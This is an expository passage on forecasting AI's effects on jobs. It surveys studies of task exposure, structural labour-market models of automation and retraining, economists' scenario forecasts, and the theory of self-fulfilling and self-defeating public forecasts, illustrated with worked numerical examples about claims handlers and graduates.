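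*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) used eight AI models to rate 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies for exposure to AI. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together explained only 4.0%. Two civil servants with the same profession and grade can therefore have very different exposure, and most roles contain some work that AI could take and some that it could not. This gives managers considerable room to redesign jobs and makes an occupation's average score a poor guide to any particular post.

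Recruitment fell more in roles more exposed to AI. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10% fewer vacancies for a typical role, though Ledingham and colleagues do not treat this as proof that AI caused the fall. Roles whose exposure was spread unevenly over their tasks seemed to lose fewer vacancies, as Hampole and colleagues would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

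An LLM also redesigned 10,000 of the roles without seeing their exposure scores. In its proposals, administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, and assurance work, such as reviewing AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. Much of the remaining freed time went to routine reporting and monitoring, so the redesigned roles were about as exposed as the old ones. When the LLM redesigned 80 whole teams, it merged overlapping roles. The number of distinct roles fell by 17.7% and the number of staff by 6.4%, with the losses in junior and middle grades. These are an LLM's proposals, not managers' decisions. The team exercise also included a cut in headcount from the start, so it is better evidence about which posts a reorganisation might remove than about how many.

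## Structural models and what they hold fixed

A forecaster who accepts that firms redesign jobs and workers move between them has to predict those choices as well as the progress of AI. Economists do this with structural models. They write equations describing people's aims and constraints, then use past data to estimate the numbers in them, such as how much a worker dislikes changing occupation. They then change the technology in the model and compute a new equilibrium, a set of wages, prices and job choices at which nobody would gain by choosing differently. This calculation gives the number of claims handlers, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume that it falls by 30%.

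The method answers the Lucas critique only if the estimated numbers stay the same under the change being forecast, which is more plausible for some than for others. A worker's dislike of starting again in a new occupation probably doesn't depend much on what software can do, but how easily software can replace a claims handler certainly does. If a model leaves out a choice, its forecast holds that choice fixed, just as the simple forecast did.

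### Winners and losers in the same occupation

An exposure score is the same for everybody in an occupation, although two people with the same job title can be good at different parts of it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a model around that difference. Each occupation combines several tasks, and a task's weight is the share of working time it takes. Each worker has a level of skill in every task, which never changes, and chooses an occupation for its pay and for personal reasons. The worker then has to do all of the occupation's tasks, including the ones they are bad at. Leaving out chance variation, pay is

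log wage = μ + A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + Aₙsₙ

where each s is the logarithm of the worker's skill in a task, the weights A add up to one, and μ is the same for everyone in the occupation.

When a machine takes over a task, its weight drops to zero and the other weights grow in proportion. The worker's pay then changes by

change in log wage = Δμ + E × (m − s)

Here E is the occupation's exposure, meaning the old weight of the automated task. The worker's skill in that task is s, and their average skill in the remaining tasks is m. Δμ combines the loss of work to the machine with the gain from cheaper production, and is again the same for everyone in the occupation.

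Suppose that software takes over reading documents, which fills 40% of a claims handler's week, and that Δμ is zero. The table compares two handlers who earn the same before the change.

| Handler | Log skill with documents | Log skill in the other tasks | Hourly pay before | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with documents | 0.50 | 0 | $28 | $23 |
| Best at everything else | 0 | 0.33 | $28 | $32 |

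Both workers have the same exposure, but one loses $5 an hour and the other gains $4. Exposure multiplies the difference between a worker's skills but does not indicate whether that difference is positive or negative. Freund and Mann therefore interpret exposure as potential for change.

Exposure affects the average worker because people tend to choose work they are good at. If an occupation involves only a little document work, few people joined it for the documents, and automation leaves them more time for what they do best. Occupations that are mostly document work attract people who are unusually good with documents, and automation replaces that skill. In the newer version of the model, which Freund and Mann (2026) presented in June 2026, moderate exposure raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them.

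Nobody records how good individual workers are at each task, so Freund and Mann infer it from pay and job choices. In their example, software engineers write code, and economists write both code and prose. If someone has worked as both, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write. If someone has only been an economist, that choice suggests they were not good enough at coding to be better off as an engineer.

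The pay and job histories come from 6,033 people in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a group of Americans since 1979, when they were young. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had an LLM estimate how much time each occupation gives to each kind. One kind of task takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations. They then estimated the distribution of skills that makes the observed wages and job choices most likely.

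The model reproduces each occupation's share of employment closely, with a correlation of 0.94, and its average pay less closely, at 0.49. Freund and Mann also applied it to an earlier technology, computers. They kept workers' skills the same and computed one equilibrium with task weights from before 2000 and another with weights from afterwards, when computers had taken over more routine work. The difference between the two matches other researchers' findings that social skills became better rewarded and employment moved from middle-paid jobs towards the best and worst paid. Changing the technology while holding the estimated skills fixed is the right kind of test for an answer to Lucas. This test is still easier than a real forecast, because the skill estimates used wages and job choices from after 2000.

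For AI, Freund and Mann assume that machines take over the share of each kind of task that Eloundou and colleagues rate as fully automatable, so any errors in those exposure ratings carry over into their results. They also assume that the machine is only just good enough to be worth using, which leaves out the gains from software that is far cheaper than a person.

The two versions of the model differ on who loses most. The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, and people who specialised in processing information leave exposed office jobs and take a pay cut elsewhere. Colleagues who are better with customers or at coordinating work stay and gain, and the largest gains go to newcomers whom the automated tasks used to keep out. The 2026 version lets prices change, and both the largest gains and the largest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations.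 The losers stay because automation has also cut what they could earn in the occupations they would be most likely to move to. Freund and Mann call them "trapped". They also re-estimated the model, so prices may not explain all of the difference. Still, a government that relied on the 2025 version would look for people who had left exposed jobs, and might miss those who stayed on lower pay.

### Learning on the job, and tasks that get easier

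Workers' skills don't improve in Freund and Mann's model, but Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers learn. Each year from age 25 to 64, workers choose an occupation with the future in mind, so they may accept lower pay in a job that teaches them something valuable. They learn most from tasks slightly beyond their ability and little from tasks far beyond it. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that changing occupation is as unwelcome to workers as a 29% loss of pay.

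They use the same survey of young Americans, which includes scores from a military aptitude test, and measure manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. O\*NET lists skill requirements for occupations but not for tasks, so they use LLMs to rate the tasks' requirements on O\*NET's seven-point scale.

AI in this model can automate tasks, speed them up, and simplify them by lowering their skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker one point short of a requirement in one skill is about 4% less productive at the task. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so at two points it is about 16%. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was two points short becomes 14% more productive, the worker who was one point short gains 4.5%, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

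The model's three scenarios for AI progress (slow, moderate and rapid) come from the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. LLMs, mainly Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, estimated what AI in each scenario could do with each task. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25% of working time on average and can do 22% of tasks without a person. Average wages rise by 27.6% in the long run. Speeding up tasks adds 22 percentage points and automation adds 8, while simplification subtracts 3. Simplification lowers wages because workers learn less from easier tasks and their skills decline, an effect that no model with fixed skills could produce.

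Simplification also narrows pay gaps. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, whereas without simplification it would rise slightly. Occupations that become easier tend to gain workers and lose relative pay, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts. Architecture and engineering occupations, for example, have one of the largest increases in employment share and one of the largest falls in average wages. Among business operations specialists, who include management analysts, simplification brings in new workers but automation removes slightly more, so employment falls by 3% and wages stay flat.

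These results assume that everybody uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt relax this by adding a cost of adoption, which they infer from a survey of who used generative AI at work in 2024. The cost is between 22% and 28% of a worker's output, and is highest for the workers who learn most slowly. Adding it shrinks the rise in average wages from 27.6% to 0.3%, but the fall in the pay ratio only from 24% to 15%. The forecast for inequality is therefore fairly robust, while the forecast for average pay depends almost entirely on a cost estimated about two years after ChatGPT's release. Some people who were not using AI in 2024 may just not have started yet, and this delay is included in the estimated cost. Althoff and Reichardt expect the cost to fall and call the estimate conservative.

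When tested against other data, the model predicts people's moves between 22 broad groups of occupations reasonably well (a correlation of 0.56), but it does much worse with 93 narrower groups (0.20). It could therefore support a forecast that many clerks will leave office work, but not one about which jobs they will take.

Job adverts offer some support for simplification. Adverts for the occupations that the LLMs expected AI to simplify most have used less specialised vocabulary since 2022, and the gap had reached 0.4 standard deviations by early 2026. The trend was absent before 2022, but chatbot-written adverts could again explain part of the change.

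### AI that learns from the workers it might replace

In both of these models, AI arrives from outside, already able to do certain tasks. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that companies have to train AI on data generated by workers, including their own staff. On this view, an insurer that fires all its claims handlers also loses its source of new training examples.

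The researchers linked a US Census Bureau survey of companies' use of AI to tax records of employees' pay. The sample contains about 95,000 annual observations of workers at 900 firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. Using the exposure measure from Hampole et al., they compared workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with coworkers at the same firm in the same year. After adoption, the most exposed workers' wages grew 2% to 3% faster, and these workers were no more likely than their coworkers to have the very low earnings that suggest a layoff.

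Some workers did worse than the average suggests. At firms that shrank after adopting AI, wage growth for exposed workers was between 5.7 and 7.3 log points (roughly 6% to 7%) lower by 2023. These firms are rare, so they have little effect on the average. In the Census survey, 6% of the firms using AI said it had led them to cut staff, almost 11% said it had led them to add staff, and 83% reported no change.

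The study also provides little evidence about chatbots, since most of these firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. The exposure measure dates from the same period and gives insurance underwriters, who assess written applications, a score of zero. The sample is unusually well paid, at an average of $108,100 a year. Comparing colleagues with each other also can't show whether a firm stopped hiring.

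The model turns automation into a choice for the employer. Each worker has some skills that a machine could learn and others that it could not. While the worker does the job, the firm gathers data on the learnable skills, and it can also buy data. It then has three options:

- Leave the job as it is, with the worker dividing their time between both kinds of skill.
- Automate part of the job, so that the data replace the learnable skills and the worker spends all their time on the rest.
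- Fire the worker and produce with the data alone.

Before the cost of running the AI, output from a partly automated job is

Y = (h^ρ + d^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where h is the skill that a machine cannot learn, d is the data, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. Chequer and colleagues estimate that ρ is 0.484, mainly from the faster wage growth of exposed workers, since workers whom AI could easily replace would not have been likely to get a rise.

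To see why this number matters, suppose a worker has one unit of each kind of skill. The firm has complete data on the learnable half, pays the worker 60% of output and gives up 46% of output to run the AI, as in the researchers' estimate. The table shows what the firm keeps in a single period.

| The firm's choice | If ρ = 0.484 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Worker with AI | 0.90 | 0.43 |
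| AI alone | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Half of the worker's skill is exposed in both columns. With the estimated ρ, the firm keeps the worker and adds AI, but with perfect substitutes it does best by firing the worker.

Chequer and colleagues then simulated what happens if AI improves over the 20 years to 2042. In the model, workers who lose their jobs can pay to retrain in skills that machines cannot learn. The table gives the long-run results.

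| What changes | Unemployment | Retraining rate | Average wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | 17.4% | |
| AI costs 90% less to use | 4.4% | 3.7% | +46.5% |
| AI can learn nine times as much of workers' skill | 6.3% | 68.7% | +9.8% |
| Both of the above | 5.0% | 56.5% | +59.2% |
| AI's data go out of date 90% less often | 6.2% | 34.1% | −1.5% |
| AI and workers become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | 32.8% | +89.2% |
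| Perfect substitutes, and AI can learn nine times as much | 14.8% | 62.0% | +93.4% |

The researchers conclude that extreme shocks do not cause widespread displacement, because workers retrain and remain valuable both for production and as a source of data. In every simulation that keeps ρ at 0.484, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%. In the last row, where ρ rises to one and AI can learn far more, unemployment reaches almost 15%. Average wages still nearly double in that row, presumably because the average covers only people with jobs.

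The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on how well a ρ estimated from firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022 applies to 2042. The wage response to early AI may not predict the response to a very different kind, as in Lucas's example of a tax credit that firms had learned to treat as permanent. Chequer and colleagues deserve credit for simulating the change and reporting the result. They have also linked firms' use of chatbots to pay records for 2024, but as of July 2026 the Census Bureau had not cleared those results for release. A smaller wage gain for exposed workers in the new data would point to a higher ρ.

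The results also depend heavily on retraining. The researchers set its cost so that the model would roughly match studies of displaced workers, in which 15% retrained and their pay rose by 9%. In the model, 69% retrain when AI can learn nine times as much. The model assumes that firms create vacancies for whoever is available, so a retrained worker's pay and chance of a job do not depend on how many others took the same course. This makes the model much easier to solve. In reality, if most displaced office workers trained as electricians, electricians' pay would probably fall.

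### Choices the models leave out

The three models let different things adjust, and the table compares them.

| | Freund and Mann, 2026 version | Althoff and Reichardt | Chequer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can workers gain skills? | No | Yes, on the job | Yes, on the job and by retraining |
| Do prices fall when an occupation produces more? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can workers become unemployed? | No | No | Yes |
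| Can a firm decide against using AI? | No | Yes, in one version | Yes |
| Where do AI's abilities come from? | The 2023 exposure ratings | LLMs' ratings of each task | Similarity between AI specialists' work and O\*NET tasks |

Every model needs some measure of exposure to AI, so better measures would still improve the forecasts. None of the three models lets firms redraw the boundaries between occupations. An insurer can move a claims handler's time from letters to phone calls, but it cannot merge the handler's job with the damage inspector's. Althoff and Reichardt list this restriction among the limitations of their model.

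Expectations, which mattered most to Lucas, get limited treatment in these models. Freund and Mann's workers have no reason to look ahead, because their skills are fixed and they can change occupation freely. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI arrives as a single surprise, after which everyone correctly foresees future prices. In Chequer and colleagues' model, the first improvement is a surprise, and people then know that the next has a 1 in 24 chance of arriving each quarter. An insurer in that model might hold back from hiring because it expects better AI, as in the earlier example, but never because of a mistaken forecast. Althoff and Reichardt also calculate which college majors would gain value, with engineering near the top and law and political science near the bottom, but their model doesn't include students choosing a major in response.

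Two of the models follow the economy through the change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that standard task models only compare the economy before and after a technology arrives. In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, people already working when AI arrives gain the equivalent of a permanent pay rise of 15% to 45%. Outcomes vary most among older workers, who have little time to learn new skills and so depend more on the ones they already have. But nobody in this model can be unemployed, so a 60-year-old clerk always finds another job at once and can be worse off only by disliking the move or taking a pay cut.

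### Tasks that do not exist yet

Computer-controlled machine tools, which spread in the late 20th century, changed machinists' work from positioning tools by hand to programming and monitoring the machines. A forecaster who rated a list of machinists' tasks beforehand would have missed programming, because it was not on the list. All the models share this problem. In Freund and Mann's model, the time freed by automating a task goes to the other old tasks in proportion to their weights. Chequer and colleagues use "new work" to mean a shift of time towards skills that machines cannot learn, but the worker already had those skills. Althoff and Reichardt say that their method could include new tasks, but that it is particularly hard to measure what those tasks would be and which skills they would need.

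A modest new task can change a forecast considerably. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers who each work 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the time their old tasks take to 28 hours. The insurer would then need only 70 handlers. If checking the AI's summaries and letters adds six hours, it would need 85, and the forecast job losses would halve from 30 to 15. A forecaster couldn't calculate those six hours from the old task list, because it doesn't include the checking.

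Some survey evidence suggests that new tasks are already appearing about as often as old ones disappear. In figures cited by the economics blog Noahpinion, 11% of firms using AI say it introduced a task that nobody had been doing, 10% say it performed a task that an employee used to do, and 44% say it supplemented or enhanced an employee's existing work. These are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many hours the new and lost tasks take. The AI may also perform some of the new tasks itself, such as summarising calls that nobody used to write up, and these create little work for people.

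### What economists expect if AI progresses rapidly

Economists can also forecast without a formal model, using their judgement to account for what a model leaves out. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. They asked for predictions under each of the three scenarios that Althoff and Reichardt later used. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 outperforms freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and is as cheap and reliable as people are now. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation or slow adoption might still delay the effects.

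The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows their typical forecasts for the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), which was 62.6% in 2025. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* lists the figures.

| Scenario for AI progress by 2030 | Participation rate in 2050 |
|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% |
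| Moderate | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 55.0% |

Participation falls even with slow progress, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs. In that scenario, the economists also expected annual economic growth of 3.5% by 2050 and unemployment of 6%, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

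That 6% is close to the 6.2% and 6.3% in the harsher simulations of Chequer and colleagues, but the two forecasts describe different labour markets. Every worker in the model either has a job or is looking for one. The economists expected many people to leave the labour force, and those people do not count as unemployed. With participation of 55% and unemployment of 6%, about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job, compared with 60 in 2025. In the simulation in which AI can learn nine times as much, the share of workers with a job falls only from 95.5% to 93.7%.

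Althoff and Reichardt make a similar comparison for growth. The economists' moderate scenario implies that AI adds about 23% to the size of the economy by 2050, close to the 27.6% rise in wages that the model gives without adoption costs. With those costs, the model gives a rise of 0.3%. Total output and average wages can also grow at different rates, for example if owners of AI companies receive most of the gains. The model leaves out income from capital.

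The economists' forecasts for participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario varied widely, from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61.0% at the 90th. Some people in the industry expect worse, and sooner. Karger and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The 14.8% in the last row of the simulations is within that range, but it occurs only after AI has become a perfect substitute and the share of skill it can learn has risen ninefold. The disagreement is then largely about whether and how soon those two changes will happen, which pay records from 2021 to 2023 cannot show.

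### When AI can do the remaining tasks and the new ones

In all three models, people keep some work that AI cannot do. Freund and Mann's formula compares a worker's skill in the automated task with their average skill in the remaining tasks, which is undefined when no tasks remain. Althoff and Reichardt's wage equation also needs at least one task that AI cannot do. They report that AI could automate all 12 tasks of a telemarketer, but their model uses 93 broad groups, which puts telemarketers with other sales workers who still have tasks AI cannot do. Even the most pessimistic simulation of Chequer and colleagues leaves about a quarter of new workers' skill beyond AI's reach.

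*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) covers people with no such tasks. Its model includes workers who are perfect substitutes for AI, and their wage equals the price of the AI that could do the same work. If software decides a disputed claim for $2 and a claims handler decides four an hour, no insurer would pay the handler more than $8 an hour for those decisions. If the price of the software halves, so does the most the handler can earn, even if handlers are scarce. In the model, if these workers cannot move into building AI, their wages keep falling.

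Other workers do better in the same model. The workers companies need both to build AI and to use it gain the most, and those who specialise in producing final goods receive a constant share of a growing economy. Both groups' gains depend on AI being unable to do their work. Karger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which AI can do almost all jobs. In that model, productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

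New tasks would protect workers only while people did them better or more cheaply than AI. If companies train AI on data from their own staff, as Chequer and colleagues assume, the first people to do a new task also produce the examples AI learns from. How long the protection lasts then depends on how quickly firms collect those examples. The researchers estimate a 19% chance each quarter that a firm adds another step of data about a worker's job, so each step takes a little over a year on average. They estimated that rate from wages between 2021 and 2023, and none of the simulations in the table above uses a faster one.

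## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is reflexive if its publication changes the outcome it predicts. For example, university applicants might read Althoff and Reichardt's ranking of college majors, and many might switch from law, near the bottom, to engineering, near the top. By the time they graduated, more engineers and fewer lawyers would be looking for work than the researchers assumed, and the gap between the two degrees would probably be smaller than predicted.

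### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an invented bank that is solvent in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail, and their withdrawals ruin it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He noted that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prediction fails. It is now usually called a self-defeating forecast. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, gives the example of a traffic service whose prediction of a quiet road leads drivers to fill it.

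Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to expose because the forecaster can point to the outcome as proof. Merton's bank did fail, as predicted, but it was sound until the rumor of its insolvency caused a run.

The Lucas critique concerns a different reaction, in which people respond to a policy or a technology whether or not anyone has made a prediction about it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. That distinction suggests a test. If a forecaster keeps an exposure forecast private and the link between exposure and jobs still shifts, for example because insurers redesign jobs around their new software, the Lucas critique applies. If the outcome differs only when the forecaster publishes, the forecast is reflexive.

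Adaptation to AI and adaptation to forecasts can each happen without the other. An insurer that has never seen a jobs forecast may merge two jobs after buying AI software, while a confident prediction about software that never works could leave a degree course without students. The two problems are still related because people act on expectations in both. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes reflexivity as central to the Lucas critique.

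### When a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that the tools of economics and statistics alone could not produce accurate economic forecasts, because people react to forecasts. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani replied with a study of prices, and Herbert Simon with a study of election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. They showed that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance, and that under certain conditions at least one forecast will come true after publication.

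Suppose that 100 students are considering a degree, and that forecasters predict that f% of its graduates will lack jobs. Each percentage point puts off one student, so 100 − f enter. The field can absorb 60 graduates, and each one beyond that adds half a percentage point to the share without jobs. The outcome is

y = (100 − f − 60) ÷ 2 = 20 − f ÷ 2

With no published forecast, all 100 students enter and 20% of graduates lack jobs, so a private forecast of 20% is correct. If the forecaster publishes it, only 80 students enter and the figure falls to 10%, making the forecast wrong. But if the forecaster publishes 13.3%, 86.7 students enter. The percentage without jobs is half the number of entrants above 60, which is 13.3, so the forecast is correct. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point, because putting it into the formula returns the same number.

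Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain with a drawing why a fixed point exists. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the outcome up the side on the same scale. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The outcome after a forecast of 0% is a point on the left edge, and the outcome after a forecast of 100% is a point on the right edge. Any unbroken line that joins these two points and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

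The argument works only if the outcome has limits, as a percentage does, and the reaction to the forecast is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the result hardly ever applies.

Education has many thresholds that could cause such jumps. Suppose a careers service stops recommending the degree whenever the forecast share of graduates without jobs reaches 10%, and that 100 students enter with the recommendation and 60 without it. Any forecast below 10% then leads to 20% of graduates lacking jobs, and any forecast of 10% or more leads to none lacking jobs, so no single number is correct.

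Perdomo shows that a forecaster who chooses at random can still make calibrated predictions, which match the outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the careers service example, the forecaster could toss a coin each year to choose between 9.9% and 10%. The outcome would be 20% in about half the years and zero in the rest, which averages about 10%, as predicted, but each year's forecast would be wrong by about ten points. Perdomo proves more generally that perfectly calibrated predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

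Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it takes a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's result requires the forecaster to know the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

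### Correcting the forecast after each outcome

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish a number, observe the outcome and adjust. Machine learning engineers do something similar when they retrain a model on new data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens if the model has changed that data. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model.

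In the example of the graduates, suppose the forecaster first forecasts 0% and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast. The table compares the original students with others who react twice as strongly, so that 100 − 2f of them enter.

| Forecast | If 100 − f students enter | If 100 − 2f students enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 0% |
| 2nd | 20% | 20% |
| 3rd | 10% | 0% |
| 4th | 15% | 20% |
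| 5th | 12.5% | 0% |
| 6th | 13.75% | 20% |
| Correct forecast | 13.3% | 10% |

The forecasts in the middle column settle near 13.3%. Those in the last column swing between 0% and 20% forever, although a published forecast of 10% would be correct.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they move when the model changes by one unit. γ is how sharply the forecaster's penalty for errors curves, and β is how quickly the penalty's slope can change. If the penalty is the square of the error, γ and β are equal, and the condition requires a one-point change in the forecast to move the outcome by less than one point. In the middle column, the outcome moves by half a point, so the distance from the correct forecast halves with each retraining. In the last column, it moves by a full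 point, so the distance never shrinks. Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions does not hold.

With the second group of students, a forecaster who published 0% and saw 20% could do better by moving only halfway, to 10%, which is correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar method that combines the results of several earlier rounds instead of using only the latest.

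The theory fits jobs forecasts imperfectly. Perdomo and colleagues had in mind systems that predict each person's outcome separately, whereas a jobs forecast is usually one number for a whole occupation, as in the 1954 work. Their basic framework also assumes that the same model always gets the same response. That would not hold if AI cut the number of graduates the field could absorb from 60 to 45 while the students were at university. The correct forecast for the first group would rise from 13.3% to 18.3%, and the forecaster would be adjusting towards a number that had changed.

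### Accuracy as an incentive to exaggerate

Lee's proposal to score published forecasts repeatedly runs into difficulty when forecasters can influence the outcome, because they may improve their scores by publishing something they don't believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every scoring rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, there are cases where only one forecast is correct but a different one scores better.

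Suppose, for example, that the forecaster for the first group of students is penalized by the squared error for each graduate, counting a graduate without a job as 1 and one with a job as 0. Publishing the correct 13.3% gives an average penalty of 0.116. Publishing 22.5% deters more students, so only 8.75% of graduates lack jobs, and the average penalty falls to 0.099. The exaggerated forecast scores better because graduates' outcomes are easier to predict when almost all of them find work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and connect it with the forecaster's power.

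Uncertainty about the reaction also distorts forecasts. In *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), which studies forecasts that guide policy, a forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react can fully correct for the reaction, but one who is unsure generally does best with a biased forecast. Suppose each percentage point in the published forecast is equally likely to put off 0.4 students or 1.6, instead of exactly one. A forecaster who wants the smallest squared error for the overall rate should publish 12.8%, although the outcome will average 13.6%. The lower forecast makes the outcome depend less on a reaction that the forecaster cannot predict.

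### Cobweb cycles in the supply of graduates

Similar swings can occur without a published forecast if students use today's pay to predict pay when they graduate. Economists call the result a cobweb cycle, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes one for American engineers:

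1. Demand jumps, as it did when the government founded NASA in 1958. Training takes four years, so the number of engineers stays about the same at first. Pay rises and employers complain of a shortage.
2. High pay attracts many more students to engineering.
3. Four years later they all enter the market, pay drops and people talk of a glut.
4. Enrolment falls, which leads to another shortage four years after that.

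Richard Freeman's *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) applied this idea to the American market from 1948 to 1972. In a later thesis, Peter Syverson repeated the analysis, extended it to 1986, and found that starting salaries and research spending had an important influence on how many students chose engineering.

Students may be less short-sighted than the simple cobweb model assumes. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, confirmed that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but their data fit reasonably well with a model in which students look ahead to some extent. The National Academy of Engineering adds that markets settle faster when students look ahead and when employers can recruit immigrants instead of waiting four years for new graduates. Looking ahead is hard without information. Borghans and co-authors (1996),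 in *Labor-Market Information and the Choice of Vocational Specialization*, compared Dutch technical school students with two extremes, the cobweb model and perfectly rational expectations, and found large mismatches caused by labour market changes that students had not anticipated.

A good public forecast could therefore dampen a cobweb by showing students in a shortage how many others are already training, while a poor one could keep it going. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964 by adding public forecasts to a cobweb model of farm prices. When the forecasts were perfect and the market was stable to begin with, prices swung less and less until they reached equilibrium, but when the forecasts were imperfect, prices never reached it.

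If each outcome in the table took four years to appear, even the forecasts in the middle column would need 16 years to come within one point of 13.3%. Forecasters who revise their AI exposure forecasts every year will have published several before the first affected students graduate, so they cannot use those students' outcomes in these revisions.

### Firms that stop training juniors

Students tend to make job forecasts self-defeating because each student gains when others avoid the same field. Palacio-Vera calls such people, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, "hermits". "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and tend to make forecasts come true.

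Employers who train junior staff could be trackers. Suppose ten insurers each send ten junior claims handlers a year to a shared training college, which needs 50 trainees to stay open. An insurer sends its juniors only if it expects the college to survive. A consultancy then predicts that AI will eliminate junior claims handling. If five insurers believe the forecast and withdraw, the other five still send 50 trainees, the college stays open and the forecast is wrong. If six withdraw, only 40 trainees remain, the college closes and junior posts disappear at all ten insurers because there is nowhere to train new staff.

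In this example, a forecast that junior posts will survive is correct if everyone believes it, and so is a forecast that they will disappear. The AI is the same in both cases and may be unable to do the juniors' work. Palacio-Vera concludes that when everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even if a private one could not be. A consultant who kept the forecast private would have to guess what the insurers believed.

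The damage might also make the forecast look more accurate over time. After ten years without new recruits, the insurers would be short of experienced handlers and might buy AI software they would once have rejected as not good enough. An analyst would then find few people and heavy use of AI in an exposed occupation, and could easily conclude that AI had replaced the workers.

Merton's main application suggests how to tell the difference. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers facing strikes. Where unions admitted Black workers, strikebreaking among them virtually disappeared, which showed that exclusion had caused it. The equivalent test for insurers is whether firms that kept training juniors, and gave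 them the same AI tools, still found them worth employing.

### Ignored, disbelieved and contradictory forecasts

Some people respond to labour market forecasts, at least when the information reaches them directly. In a Dutch experiment with 28,186 secondary school students, de Koning (2026) found that those who received information on job opportunities and pay chose courses with better prospects. The information on opportunities came from six-year forecasts, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Labor Market Information and Education Decisions*. One objection is that hardly anyone reads such forecasts. If all 100 students ignore the forecast, 20% of graduates lack jobs whatever the forecaster publishes. The forecast would also change little if students already knew everything in it.

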